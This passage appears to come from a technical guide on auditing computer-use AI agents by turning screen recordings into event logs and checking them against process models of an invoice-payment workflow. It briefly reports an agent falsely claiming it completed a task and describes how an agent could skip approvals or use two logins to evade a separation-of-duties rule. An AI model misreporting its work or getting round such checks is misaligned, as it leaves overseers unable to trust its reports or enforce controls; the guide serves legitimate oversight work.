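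| Attempt read as completed | The first click on "Post payment" fails and the second works | A, B, C, D, D, E | False alarm about a double payment |

The order in the table is wrong because matching takes several events. Matching comes before payment if the log uses the time the purchase order was opened, but after payment if it uses the time the agent ticked "matched". Checking a rule that one activity must finish before another begins requires both start and end times in the log. Poor labels can also put activities in the wrong order. In a process model that Pegoraro and colleagues built from SnapLog's brownie log, "Add Water" comes before "Get Water", and reading the instructions on the box comes near the end.

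Failed attempts that look like successes are a particular problem with agents, because the agent may report success. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an example from a Linux desktop, where an agent claimed to have clicked the "Do Not Disturb" switch and turned the mode on. A second agent found the screenshots inconclusive and ran commands on the machine, which confirmed that the first agent had failed. For a payment, the equivalent check is to look for the entry in the accounting server's log.

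*OS-Themis* (2026), a system for judging agents' work, has a suitable rule for this. Its verifier may use the agent's history for context but must not treat it as proof without visual confirmation. If the later screenshot shows an error or a clearly unchanged screen, the verifier should lean towards "failure". For other contradictions, it should choose "uncertain".

That rule can fail when a page loads slowly. If the server takes four seconds to post a payment and the recorder takes its second screenshot after one second, the screen will not have changed and the verifier is likely to return "failure". The word "Done" then appears after the agent's next click, and the labeller may attribute the payment to that click. EchoPath's short wait reduces the risk, and when the outcome is "pending", the auditor should check later screenshots before deciding.

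Pop-ups cause the opposite mistake, an invented event, because the screen changes without any action by the agent. Chen and colleagues found that sudden pop-ups made realistic recordings harder to interpret. In the table's example of this mistake, the labeller could avoid it by reading the invoice number in the notification.

A pattern that relies on coordinates fails if the "Approve" and "Reject" buttons swap places. One that uses the buttons' names still works after the swap, but fails if they are renamed. A trained classifier's failures may be harder to notice. Kratsch and colleagues' prototype missed 12 activities in the three test cases with a cook who did not appear in its training videos, almost half of all its misses. A classifier trained on one version of an accounting program could similarly miss activities in the next version.

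Near-identical forms are hard to tell apart even when nothing has changed. A company's payment form and credit-note form may have the same fields and buttons and differ only in their titles. EchoPath checks that it is on the right screen partly by searching for a stored picture of the button it needs. Zhao and colleagues tested this check on 50 screenshots from the wrong starting point, taken from a different application where possible, and it accepted 11 of them. A matching button is weak evidence of which form is open, so the labeller should also read the title.

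Together, such errors can distort an audit. Kratsch and colleagues compared two logs of the same 12 crêpes being made with the recipes. They measured fitness, which is how much of the recorded behaviour a process model can reproduce. The log based on human annotations scored 97.98%, and the prototype's log scored 79.81%. Both logs covered the same cooking, so the difference comes from the labelling.

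Even the lower score was too high, because in six of the 12 cases the comparison software matched the crêpe to the wrong recipe, which fitted the faulty labels better. Something similar could happen with invoices. If the log omits C from a €14,000 case and the comparison ignores the amount, the case will match the route for small invoices perfectly.

### Labels that are too coarse or too fine

Correct labels can still mislead if they are at the wrong level of detail. If the labeller calls everything between opening the invoice and filing it "process payment", the log reads A, process payment, E, whether or not anybody approved the invoice. In a mild case from SnapLog's brownie data, the label "Use the Oven" covers both preheating the oven and putting the pan in, so the log can't show whether the cook preheated the oven first.

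Labels that are too fine create false deviations instead. "Click amount field" and "type amount" do not appear in the approved workflow, so a direct comparison would report them as extra steps. The level of detail depends heavily on the labeller's instructions. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) uses a prompt that tells the labeller to identify the smallest clear actions, but to count typing a whole sentence as one action rather than dozens of keystrokes. For an audit, the labels should be as detailed as the workflow's rules. If the workflow requires the agent to compare the price and the quantity separately, "match to purchase order" is too coarse.

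A labeller can also split one activity into several with the same name. Kratsch and colleagues' prototype did this often, and merging consecutive repeats reduced its log from 136 activities to 107. Merging makes sense for an activity like stirring batter. In an invoice log, it would remove the false alarm when an agent looks at the purchase order twice and is logged as A, B, B, C, D, E. But it would also hide a real double payment to the supplier by turning A, B, C, D, D, E into A, B, C, D, E. Before merging two payments, the auditor should check whether they have the same payment reference.

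## Separating interleaved tasks into cases

Suppose an agent has two invoices to pay in one session, number 2051 for €14,000 and number 2052 for €12,000. Both need a second approval. The agent requests approval for 2051 and starts on 2052 while it waits. In the log below, the times are illustrative and every activity is labeled correctly.

| Row | Time | Activity | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:31 | A: open invoice | 2051 |
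| 2 | 10:32 | B: match to purchase order | 2051 |
| 3 | 10:34 | A: open invoice | 2052 |
| 4 | 10:35 | B: match to purchase order | 2052 |
| 5 | 10:38 | C: obtain second approval | 2051 |
| 6 | 10:39 | D: post payment | 2052 |
| 7 | 10:40 | E: file the record | 2052 |
| 8 | 10:41 | D: post payment | 2051 |
| 9 | 10:42 | E: file the record | 2051 |

Invoice 2051 went through A, B, C, D, E, as the workflow requires. Invoice 2052 went through A, B, D, E, so the agent paid €12,000 without a second approval.

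Without the last column, an auditor might split the log after each E. The first piece would be A, B, A, B, C, D, E, which looks as if the agent opened and matched an invoice twice, obtained the approval and paid. The second would be D, E, which looks like a payment with no approval. But the first payment is for invoice 2052, which nobody approved, so the audit would miss the violation. It would also wrongly flag the second payment, which is for invoice 2051 and was approved.

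Conformance checking needs a case for every event. *Resolving Uncertain Case Identifiers in Interaction Logs* (Pegoraro, Uysal and colleagues, 2022) explains that checking whether one instance of a process fits a model requires a way to tell the instances apart. Business systems often store an identifier, such as an order number, with each transaction. An email client stores a message's recipient but not the case it concerns, and a log of clicks usually has no case label.

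The easiest solution is to give the agent one invoice per session and have the program that assigns the work write the invoice number into the log. That won't help if the assignment is "pay this morning's invoices", or if the recordings already exist.

### Cutting the log into segments

Most methods for splitting such logs come from robotic process mining, which searches recordings of office work for routines that a company could automate with a script. The first step after recording and cleaning the log is segmentation, finding the stretch of actions that makes up each execution of a task. Losing unusual executions is acceptable when the goal is to automate a routine, but an auditor may be looking for them.

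*Identifying Candidate Routines for Robotic Process Automation From Unsegmented UI Logs* (Leno, Augusto and colleagues, 2020) finds the boundaries between tasks by looking for loops. The method first removes the data from each action, so typing a particular name becomes "edit Full Name". It then draws a graph with an arrow from each action to the next. In the paper's example, a worker clicks "New Record", fills in three fields, clicks "Submit" and clicks "New Record" again. The arrow from "Submit" back to "New Record" closes a loop, so one segment ends at "Submit" and the next starts at "New Record". A second algorithm then looks for sequences of actions that recur across the segments.

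The method found every segment exactly in nine artificial logs with 100 to 2,000 task executions each. One of the researchers also recorded 50 transfers of student records and 50 reimbursement requests. When the log contained all of one task followed by all of the other, the method found 100 segments. When the two tasks alternated, it found only 50, because it could not detect where one ended and the other began.

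The researchers also tried the method on recordings by two University of Melbourne employees who processed scholarship applications. One employee confirmed that the routines it found were correct. The other had frequently switched between worksheets just to look at them, and the method found no correct routine in that recording. An agent that keeps returning to a purchase order could cause the same problem. Removing the data is also risky in an audit because the data includes the invoice number.

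Agostinelli, Marrella and Mecella, in *Automated Segmentation of User Interface Logs*, start from routines that are already known. Their method needs an interaction model of each routine, which is a diagram of its actions and the orders in which they may occur. It works in four steps:

1. Delete every action that does not appear in the model.
2. Align the remaining log with the model, and extract the actions that match.
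3. Keep these actions as one execution if they form a complete path through the model, and discard them otherwise.
4. Remove them from the log and repeat until nothing matches.

The paper works through an example about travel requests at the researchers' university but leaves a full evaluation for later. It acknowledges that if two routines share an action and their executions overlap, the method may assign that action to the wrong routine.

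*Discovering Executable Routine Specifications From User Interaction Logs* (Leno, Augusto et al., 2021) objects that such models are not available beforehand in practice. An auditor does have one, the approved workflow, but should not use it this way. For invoices above €10,000, the model is A, B, C, D, E. From the nine-row log, the method would extract one complete execution, leaving A, B, D, E, which it would discard because C is missing. The resulting event log would contain one case that matches the workflow and no sign of a second payment.

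*Interactive Segmentation of User Interface Logs* (Agostinelli, Leotta and Marrella, 2021) describes a version that derives the routines from frequent patterns in the log and has a person remove the wrong ones. This version doesn't need a ready-made model, but a violation that happens once is unlikely to form a frequent pattern.

A method that tolerates deviations is more useful to an auditor. In *Accurate and Noise-Tolerant Extraction of Routine Logs in Robotic Process Automation*, de Leoni, Khan and Agostinelli (2025) ask the user to list the actions that complete a task, such as pressing "Submit", and cut the log after each one. They count how often each action occurs in a segment and use a clustering algorithm to group segments with similar counts. If the actions were the activities A to E, a correct run would become (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and the sequence A, D, B, E would become (1, 1, 0,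 1, 1). These counts are similar, so the algorithm would probably group the faulty run with the correct ones. The segment keeps its original order, so a later comparison can still find that C is missing and that D came before B.

De Leoni and colleagues tested this on the nine artificial logs. They added errors at several rates, up to a 40% chance at each step of either deleting an action or inserting a random one. At every rate, the actions in their groups matched the true routines better than those found by three earlier methods. The comparison may favor the new method somewhat, because two of the earlier methods don't produce separate executions and the researchers had to adapt them. On 6,142 executions of 11 routines from a company's real log, the groups fitted models of the true routines almost perfectly.

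However, the researchers had removed 13,001 incomplete executions from the company's log. Abandoned work is a problem for a method that cuts only at completions. Suppose the agent obtains approval for invoice 2051, closes it without paying, and then opens and pays 2052 without approval. The first completion occurs when the agent files 2052, so the approval for 2051 and the payment of 2052 end up in the same segment. Overlapping tasks cause the same error, as the nine-row log shows.

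### Following the invoice number

An invoice number is better evidence of which case a step belongs to than the sequence of clicks. *Recognizing task-level events from user interaction data* (Rebmann and van der Aa, 2024) describes software that extracts such identifiers automatically. If a worker clicks "Save order" and the recorded value is O007501, the software takes "order" from the label and the number from the value. Steps with the same order number can then go into the same case.

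In tests on three combined logs, the software's F1 score for finding identifiers was 0.90 on one and 0.94 on another, while the third contained no identifiers. Some errors were linguistic. For example, the software missed "address" because the word can also be a verb. On a log with 200 tasks, the software found 202, while the loop-based method found 50.

Rebmann and van der Aa assume that a worker finishes one task before starting the next. A task here is a single step, such as creating or editing an order, so a worker can still alternate between orders. Their method could separate the two invoices in the nine-row log if the invoice number appeared in every activity. However, the F1 scores measure only whether the software found the identifiers, not whether it put every step in the right case.

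The auditor also has to choose the right identifier, because grouping by supplier would combine two invoices from the same company. Some actions belong to more than one case. If a manager selects both invoices in a list and clicks "Approve" once, the event log needs a C for each invoice. Agostinelli and colleagues similarly include a shared login in every execution that depends on it.

Some screens show no invoice number, so the labeller has to identify the invoice from context. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) prompts a language model to divide a recording into contiguous procedures and name the specific item each one concerns. Interrupted work on one invoice would become several procedures, which an auditor could rejoin if they were all named "invoice 2051".

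### Task Model Induction

Jiang and colleagues' method, Task Model Induction (TMI), lets a task stop and resume. Its first stage turns the screenshots and input actions into activities, each serving one local objective, such as submitting a design change request. The language model GPT-5.4 performs every stage.

The model assigns each activity to a task, in order, without being given the tasks or their number in advance. It keeps a profile of each task, with a summary and a short list of identifiers such as file names, people and projects. It adds each new activity to the task with the closest profile or, if none fits, starts a new task. It then updates that task's profile.

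The profile includes identifiers because a summary can change as the work moves between applications. In one recorded session, somebody built a user-study website that had one name in the code editor and another in the browser's address bar. With both names in the profile, the model could keep the editing and the testing in the same task. The prompt also instructs the model to assign each message to the task it is about, not to a general "communication" task. An email asking for approval of invoice 2051 should therefore be grouped with the other work on that invoice.

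When the user returns to a task after a long interruption, the model may wrongly treat it as a new one. So after the recording ends, a second prompt has the model review all the tasks and merge those with the same objective.

### Tests on spliced sessions

Jiang and colleagues tested the assignment on 38 recordings of people at work, 42.8 hours in total. Each recording covered one of 15 assigned tasks in fields such as data analysis, engineering and design. For each test, they chose 2 to 15 tasks and one recording of each. They cut every recording into two, three or four pieces and shuffled the pieces into one long recording. They made 126 of these mixtures.

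They scored the results with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares two ways of grouping the same items:

ARI = (n − E) / (M − E)

n is the number of pairs of activities that both groupings put together, and E is the number expected by chance for groups of those sizes. M is the average of the number of pairs each grouping puts together. A perfect match scores 1, and random grouping scores about 0. Splitting the nine-row log after each activity E scores 0.02.

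TMI scored 0.974 on average. The score fell only slightly as the sessions were cut into more pieces, from 0.980 with two to 0.968 with four. TMI's task count was off by 0.48 on average.

A serious audit error is possible even with such a high score. Suppose a session contains 20 invoices above €10,000. Nineteen go through all five activities and one lacks only its approval, which makes 99 activities. If a method assigns an approved invoice's approval to the unapproved one and gets everything else right, its ARI is 0.979. That is better than TMI's average, but the audit would pass the unapproved invoice and flag the approved one.

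The mixtures may also have been easier to separate than real multitasking. Every piece contained at least ten activities, whereas an agent waiting for an approval might switch tasks after two. People recorded the sessions separately, so the mixtures had no actions that served two of the assigned tasks at once, such as a joint approval.

Shared software does not seem to have been much of a problem. In 96.7% of task pairs within a mixture, the two tasks shared at least one application. Mixtures that included tasks from the same field scored 0.973, compared with 0.984 for the others. But two invoices have much more in common, since they go through the same forms and steps for the same purpose and may differ only in number, supplier and amount.

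The tests did not cover this situation, because each mixture contained only distinct tasks. TMI's prompts might even make it worse, since they include instructions to prefer a small number of tasks and to merge those with the same objective. The model could reasonably treat a morning's invoices as one task called "pay supplier invoices". An auditor would have to change the prompts so that each invoice number defines its own task.

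The researchers checked a sample of the assignments by hand. The most common error, affecting 6.8% of the labels, was treating one phase of a task as a separate task. In an invoice audit, this could separate the approval from its invoice and cause a false alarm. Another 2.4% of the labels were wrong because different tasks shared a workspace, such as the same design program.

The researchers also checked whether TMI could identify the assigned task in unmixed sessions, using two language models as judges. GPT-5.5 found a match in 94.74% of the human sessions and 93.24% of 74 successful runs by coding agents. Claude Sonnet 5 found a match in 89.47% of the human sessions and 98.65% of the coding agents' runs. The coding agents called tools by name, so their runs did not test whether TMI can interpret an agent's screenshots.

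### Building a tree of goals and steps

After separating the tasks, TMI builds two trees for each one. The objective model divides the task's goal into smaller goals, down to single activities. The procedure model arranges the same activities with three operators:

- **Sequence:** the steps happen one after another.
- **For-each:** the same steps happen for each of several named items.
- **While:** the steps repeat until some condition is met.

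A program checks both trees against formal rules, such as the rule that every activity must appear, and sends any errors back to the language model to fix. The language model then combines the trees. In one example, a user sets up accounts for two reviewers. The objective model has a separate goal for each reviewer, and the procedure model has a single for-each loop. The combined tree keeps the loop and puts the goals inside it.

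If TMI treated invoices 2051 and 2052 as one task, it could produce a similar loop: for each invoice, open it, match it, obtain approval, post payment and file it. Anyone who read only the loop would think both invoices had been approved. But each step also lists the activities it covers, so an auditor could see that "obtain approval" covers one activity and "post payment" covers two, and then check which payment lacked approval.

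Jiang and colleagues had the same two judges assess how accurately the trees described the steps in the 38 original sessions. They compared TMI with a workflow summary, which an existing tool writes as a series of phases, and with direct generation, where GPT-5.4 writes the whole tree from one prompt.

| Method | Accurate step descriptions, GPT-5.5 as judge | Accurate step descriptions, Claude Sonnet 5 as judge |
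|---|---|---|
| Workflow summary | 30.3% | 68.6% |
| Direct generation | 23.4% | 47.8% |
| TMI | 74.9% | 87.8% |
| TMI, average of three repeat runs | 69.1% | 90.1% |

Both judges rank TMI first, but its lead over the workflow summary is 45 percentage points with one and 19 with the other. Two people who scored a sample of the trees agreed on 85% of their judgments, so some of the difference probably comes from what counts as accurate. GPT-5.5 marked the descriptions of about a quarter of TMI's steps as wrong, so an auditor would still have to check important steps against the screenshots.

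TMI does worse when people correct mistakes, which they did in 89% of the sessions. In straightforward work, GPT-5.5 judged that 79.0% of the smaller goals started and ended in the right place. During error correction, that share fell to 59.6%, and the accuracy of the step descriptions fell from 79.9% to 66.7%. Suppose an agent pays €41,000 instead of €14,000, reverses the payment and pays again. If TMI puts the reversal under a different goal, an auditor who looks only at the payment goal might see a double payment.

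The later stages also do not correct errors from the first stage, such as combining two approvals into one activity. Grouping errors, including activities that wrongly combined two intentions, affected about 6% of the goals.

Instructions written from the trees can also help agents perform new tasks. GPT-5 mini achieved 18.57% accuracy on new tasks with these instructions, compared with 14.29% with instructions from the best alternative source and 8.57% without instructions.

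TMI has no operator for a choice between two paths, because a recording contains only the path somebody took. For a €9,000 invoice, the tree would contain A, B, D, E in sequence. It would not show that a larger invoice needs C, or whether the agent checked the amount before skipping C. Recordings of other invoices might show that C sometimes happens, but an auditor has to consult the approved workflow to learn when C is required.

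## Writing the approved workflow as a checkable model

A manual written for clerks might require a second approval on invoices above €10,000. Before a program can check an event log against that procedure, someone has to write it as a process model, which defines which sequences of activities are allowed. The model can be a diagram of the permitted paths or a list of rules that every case must follow.

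### Places, transitions and tokens

A Petri net is a diagram of places and transitions, with arrows that run only from a place to a transition or from a transition to a place. In a model of a procedure, the transitions are the activities and the places are the stages between them. A token in a place shows how far a case has got. A transition can fire, meaning its activity can happen, if every place with an arrow to that transition holds a token. Firing removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place the transition points to.

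The usual form for a business procedure is a workflow net. Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues (2025), in *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells*, define it as a Petri net with one start place that no arrow enters and one end place that no arrow leaves. Everything else must lie on a path between the two. A case begins with a single token in the start place. The invoice procedure needs six places and six transitions:

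| Transition | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|
| A: open invoice | Start | Opened |
| B: match to purchase order | Opened | Matched |
| C: obtain second approval | Matched | Cleared |
| Skip C | Matched | Cleared |
| D: post payment | Cleared | Paid |
| E: file the record | Paid | End |

"Skip C" is for invoices that need no second approval. It leaves no row in the event log because nobody does any work at that point.

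If M(p) is the number of tokens in place p before transition t fires, the number afterwards is

M′(p) = M(p) − F(p, t) + F(t, p)

where F is 1 if an arrow runs from the first item to the second and 0 otherwise. When A fires, "start" goes from 1 to 0 and "opened" from 0 to 1.

For the agent that performed A, D, B, E, the only token after A is in "opened". D, the payment, needs one in "cleared", so the net does not allow it at that point. Replay and alignment, the methods for comparing whole cases with a net, build on this test.

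A net can also leave the order of some steps open. If the company accepted matching and approval in either order for large invoices, A would put a token in each of two places, one for B and one for C. D would need a token from B and another from C, so the net would allow both A, B, C, D, E and A, C, B, D, E.

### The same procedure in BPMN

Few finance managers read Petri nets, but many companies draw their procedures in Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), an international standard. Its main symbols are circles for events such as the start and end, rectangles for tasks, and diamonds, called gateways, where paths split or join (Lauer, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models*). Arrows show the order. A pool encloses one organisation's process, and lanes divide the pool by department or role.

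The invoice diagram would have one lane for the agent and one for the approver. In the agent's lane, a start circle leads to rectangle A, then to B, then to a diamond labeled "Above €10,000?". The "yes" arrow crosses into the approver's lane, to rectangle C. The "no" arrow goes straight to a second diamond, where the arrow from C joins it. The second diamond leads to D, then to E, then to an end circle.

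Both diamonds are exclusive (XOR) gateways. In *Tool-Assisted Conformance Checking to Reference Process Models*, Rumpe, Stachon and colleagues (2025) explain how XOR, AND and OR gateways differ. An XOR split sends the case down one path, an AND split sends it down all of them, and an OR split can send it down several. Where paths join, an AND merge waits for every path, an OR merge waits for every active path, and an XOR merge lets each path through as it arrives.

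A company can also run the work from the diagram. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (Fillies, Fillies et al., 2026), most of whose authors work for a software vendor, describes a system that turns a BPMN diagram into a program. The program decides which activity comes next and can pause for a human decision, while a language model performs only the activities assigned to it. This makes skipped steps less likely. But if a computer-use agent has the accounting program open for its assigned activity, it may still be able to click "Post payment", so the company would still need the audit.

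### Rules instead of paths

A declarative model has no paths. It consists of rules such as "D only after B", and any case that breaks none of them is allowed. The best-known language for such rules is Declare, which offers templates with exact meanings in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf). A trace here is the sequence of activities in one case. The logic adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

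- **G** (always): true at this position and every later one
- **F** (eventually): true at this position or a later one
- **O** (once): true at this position or an earlier one
- **X** (next): true at the next position

| Rule | Formula | Result for A, D, B, E |
|---|---|---|
| D only after B | G(D → O B) | Broken, because no B precedes D |
| Every A is eventually followed by E | G(A → F E) | Kept |
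| D at most once | G(D → ¬X F D) | Kept |

The middle row uses finite traces. In a case with n activities, F E is true at position i if E occurs at some position from i to n, so a case that ends without an E has broken the rule. If traces could go on forever, no recording could show a violation, because E might still occur after the recording ends.

A rule can also hold because nothing tested it. If the agent opens an invoice and files it without paying, "D only after B" is true because D never happens. Burattin, Maggi and Sperduti discuss such "vacuously satisfied" rules in *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015). An audit report should list them separately from rules that the agent had a chance to break but followed.

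Burattin and colleagues call a procedural model such as a Petri net "closed", because it forbids whatever it does not show, and a Declare model "open". If the agent changes a supplier's bank details before paying, the change is a deviation from the invoice net, which contains no such step. The three rules in the table would allow the change, and somebody would have to think of adding a rule against it.

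For a short procedure with a fixed order, a net is therefore the safer choice. Rules suit work that can take many valid paths. For example, an agent answering a supplier's query might check emails, contracts and past payments in any order, several times each. A net showing all those paths would be hard to read, and the company may care only that every query gets a reply and that the agent changes no payment. High variety in the logs is weaker evidence for choosing rules. According to *Process Mining Handbook* (van der Aalst and Carmona, 2022), it is not uncommon for purchasing processes to show thousands of variants. Some of those will be mistakes and workarounds that nobody approved.

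The choice is mostly about readability. Barbaro and colleagues proved that Declare rules, using only three templates, can reproduce the behaviour of any workflow net that is sound (a property explained below) and never has more than one token in a place. For the invoice net, the rules would require that A happens at most once, the case ends with E, and each step after A has the step before it earlier in the case, with no repeat in between. "Skip C" counts as a step in this translation, so the rules cannot be applied directly to a log that omits it.

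### Amounts, people, deadlines and data

The net and the rules so far would accept A, B, D, E for an invoice of €14,000, because neither contains the amount. *A Holistic Approach for Soundness Verification of Decision-Aware Process Models (extended version)* (De Leoni, Felli and Montali, 2018) uses Data Petri nets, which have variables as well as tokens. A transition can read or write variables, and it may have a guard, a condition that must be true for the transition to fire. In the paper's loan example, a rejected applicant can renegotiate only if the requested amount exceeds €15,000.

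In the invoice net, A would write the amount, C would have the guard "amount > 10,000", and "skip C" would have the guard "amount ≤ 10,000". After A and B on the €14,000 invoice, only C can fire. The amount should come from the invoice itself. If it came from the payment form, an agent that mistakenly typed €1,400 there would also remove the requirement for a second approval.

Burattin and colleagues extend Declare in a similar way. Their rules can have a condition on the event that triggers the rule, a condition that links it to the other event, and a time limit. One rule can then cover the amount, the people and a deadline:

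G((D ∧ amount > 10,000) → O[0, 30 days) (C ∧ approver ≠ payer))

In words, whenever someone posts a payment above €10,000, a different person must have approved it less than 30 days earlier. (The 30-day limit is an added example.) Requiring different people for the two steps is called separation of duties. An agent that approves its own payment breaks this rule, even though its log reads A, B, C, D, E. But the rule compares account names, so an agent with access to two employees' logins could approve under one and pay under the other without breaking it. Checking a role condition, such as "the approver is a finance manager", also requires a staff list that was correct on the day of the approval.

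Some rules concern which data the agent looked at. Alizadeh, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Linking Data and Process Perspectives for Conformance Analysis*, use a CRUD matrix, named after the operations create, read, update and delete. For each activity, it lists the operations on each type of data and marks them as mandatory or optional. In their hospital example, whoever discharges a patient must create an invoice and may also read or update it. Part of a matrix for supplier invoices might look like this:

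| Activity | Purchase order | Supplier's bank details | Payment record |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: match to purchase order | Must read | – | – |
| C: obtain second approval | May read | – | – |
| D: post payment | – | Must read | Must create |

An agent that ticks "matched" without opening the purchase order now fails at B, and one that edits the bank details at any point also fails. Checking permissions alone would miss an agent that reads the order after paying, because it has used only data it is allowed to see. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore link each operation to the activity it served. Their method assumes that the system logs both. With a computer-use agent, however, the only evidence of a "read" may be a screenshot showing the order.

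### From the manual to the model

Suppose that instead of the €10,000 rule, the company's manual said, "A second approval is required for large invoices and new suppliers." One modeller might read this as large invoices from new suppliers and write the guard on C as "large ∧ new". Another might read it as all large invoices and all invoices from new suppliers, and write "large ∨ new". The two diagrams would have the same shape, but an agent that pays a €14,000 invoice from an established supplier without a second approval would pass under the first model and fail under the second.

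Matei, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling*, found the same kind of ambiguity in real policies. They had GPT-5.1 turn the diabetic kidney disease policies of two Japanese municipalities into BPMN models, 100 times each, and ran every model on the same artificial patients. The models were structurally valid, but their results varied widely. One policy, for example, listed laboratory thresholds and a criterion based on medical receipts, and one model required patients to meet both while another accepted either.

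The researchers traced the differences to particular gateways and then to passages in the text. GPT-5.1 rewrote those passages using a Tokyo government programme on the same disease. When the researchers generated 100 new models from each revised policy, more than 90% gave the same result for one municipality and 70% for the other.

Models can agree and still be wrong, as one of these rewrites shows. The original policy set the kidney function criterion at a filtration rate (eGFR) of 30 to 60. The rewrite was supposed to change as little as possible, but while making the text clearer it also changed the criterion to "below 45", in line with the Tokyo programme. A diabetic patient with a rate of 50 and no other sign of kidney damage would have met the old laboratory criteria but not the new ones.

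An auditor could still use the first half of the method by generating several models of the invoice procedure, running them on sample invoices and checking where their results differ. The samples have to vary, because if they were all small invoices from established suppliers, "large ∧ new" and "large ∨ new" would give the same result every time.

Other tests suggest that language models can write a useful draft. Lauer and colleagues gave 17 open models 105 process descriptions to turn into BPMN, and compared some of the results with diagrams by human experts. The models did well on syntax and readability but often failed to produce a valid file, and the experts were modestly better at capturing the meaning. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones are probably better. In *Automated BPMN Model Generation from Textual Process Descriptions*, Matei, Zhenirovskyy and colleagues (2026)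 rebuilt 387 diagrams from text, with an average similarity to the originals above 0.75. But they had generated the text from the diagrams, so it was probably more complete than a typical company manual.

*Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues, 2025) expresses 31 Declare rules in three wordings each. Given one sentence at a time and some worked examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 98% of the rules, but only 76% of the rules it wrote were correct. Given whole paragraphs, it found 95%, and 89% of the rules it wrote were correct. In an audit, a missing rule can cause missed violations, and an invented one can cause false alarms.

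Norouzifar and colleagues also wrote 12 deliberately unclear sentences to test whether models would ask for clarification. One was "Calculations must occur after editing", which was unclear because the log recorded the beginning and end of editing separately. "Pay after approval" would be unclear in the same way if the log separates requesting an approval from receiving it.

The person with authority over the procedure, such as the head of accounts payable, must approve the finished model, because a modeller, language model or auditor who chooses between "both" and "either" is setting company policy. The approver need not read formulas. Asking them a concrete question, such as whether a €14,000 invoice from an established supplier needs a second approval, is more useful. The answer should be stored with the rule and the sentence the rule came from.

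### Checking the model itself

A faulty model can flag correct runs or pass bad ones, so it needs checks of its own before anyone uses it. The standard one is soundness. A workflow net is sound if it meets three conditions:

- From every state that a case can reach, the case can still reach the end.
- When a token reaches the end, no other tokens remain in the net.
- Every transition can fire in at least one case.

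Suppose the modeller gives C the guard "amount > 10,000" and "skip C" the guard "amount < 10,000". An invoice for exactly €10,000 gets stuck after B, and the audit will flag every agent that pays one. A soundness check that ignores data would miss this error. *Soundness of Data-Aware Processes with Arithmetic Conditions* (Felli, Montali and Winkler, 2022) presents a tool that takes the data into account. In one of the paper's examples, a model of how the Italian police handle road fines gets stuck if one step sets a dismissal code above 1. No method can decide soundness for every net with data, but the paper's method worked on all the nets in its evaluation.

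The condition about leftover tokens catches a subtler mistake. Suppose B and C run in parallel and the modeller joins them with an XOR merge instead of an AND merge. The case moves on to payment as soon as the matching finishes, without waiting for the approval, and payment can happen again when the approval arrives. Rumpe and colleagues describe this type of mistake in a model for writing a thesis, and point out that a search for deadlocks would miss it because nothing gets stuck.

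Rules need a similar check because they can contradict each other. "D only after C" and "C only after D" together make payment impossible, yet a case with neither C nor D satisfies both. A program can convert each rule into an automaton, a simple machine that accepts the sequences that follow the rule, and combine the automata into one. If the combined automaton accepts no sequence containing D, the rules are faulty.

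A net with no second approval could still be sound, so the auditor also has to test for required controls. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for the workflow graphs of AI agents. It removes every human approval step and searches for a remaining path to a sensitive action. In the invoice net, removing C leaves a path to D through "skip C", which is correct for small invoices, so the search should use a fixed amount. At €14,000, "skip C" cannot fire, and no path to D should remain. Of 18 workflows constructed for the study, 55% broke a rule requiring human approval, though this is weak evidence of how common the fault is in practice.

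### When the procedure or the software changes

Each version of the model needs a number, a start date, the approver's name and the text it came from. The audit should use the version that applied to the case, but this can be unclear. Suppose the company lowers the limit above which invoices need a second approval from €10,000 to €5,000 on 1 December, and an agent opens an €8,000 invoice on 30 November and pays it on 2 December. The invoice needed a second approval if the payment date counts, but not if the opening date does. The person who approves the new version should decide in advance which date counts.

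A software update often doesn't change the procedure. If the "Post payment" button is renamed "Release", only the labelling instructions have to change, provided the model refers to activities and not to buttons. Those instructions need version numbers too, since an outdated set could leave every payment out of the log. But if the update makes the accounting program match invoices automatically, somebody has to decide whether B is still the agent's job, and that changes the workflow.

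After any change to the model, the soundness and approval checks have to run again. Rumpe and colleagues' tool can also compare the new version with a reference model, such as a company-wide standard. It allows extra steps but reports any step that has lost a required predecessor or successor. A good final test is to run the new version on old cases with known verdicts. If the only change is the lower limit, the verdict should change only for invoices above €5,000 and up to €10,000.

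## Discovering a process model from recorded runs

Process discovery builds a model from an event log instead of a manual. It can show an auditor what agents do across hundreds of runs, including variants nobody expected. *Agent Behavior Mining* (2026) applies it to a group of AI agents that take and prepare orders. For similar orders, the "Barista Agent" estimated the preparation time before starting in 13 cases and skipped the estimate in four. If a company has no written procedure, the usual path through the log can also serve as a draft for the head of the department to accept, correct or reject.

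### A log of ten runs

Suppose an agent handles ten invoices, one per run, and every activity has the right label. The log does not include the amounts.

| Sequence | Runs |
|---|---|
| A, B, D, E | 6 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 3 |
| A, D, B, E | 1 |

In the last run, the agent paid the invoice before matching it to the purchase order.

Many discovery algorithms begin by counting how often each activity comes immediately after another in the same case. The result is a directly-follows graph, which has a node for each activity and an arrow from one activity to another if the second ever came straight after the first.

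| Arrow | Times seen |
|---|---|
| A → B | 9 |
| D → E | 9 |
| B → D | 6 |
| B → C | 3 |
| C → D | 3 |
| A → D | 1 |
| D → B | 1 |
| B → E | 1 |

The three arrows with a count of one all come from A, D, B, E.

The graph is easy to read, but it also contains paths that no run took. For example, the arrows A → D and D → E form a path on which the agent pays without matching the invoice. An auditor who sees such a path has to check the log to see whether any run followed it.

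### The alpha algorithm

One of the first discovery algorithms was the alpha algorithm, which van der Aalst, Weijters and Măruşter published in 2004. It turns the directly-follows relations into a Petri net. If activity x comes directly before activity y but never directly after it, the algorithm treats x as a cause of y. If both orders occur, it treats the two as parallel, and if neither occurs, it treats them as unrelated.

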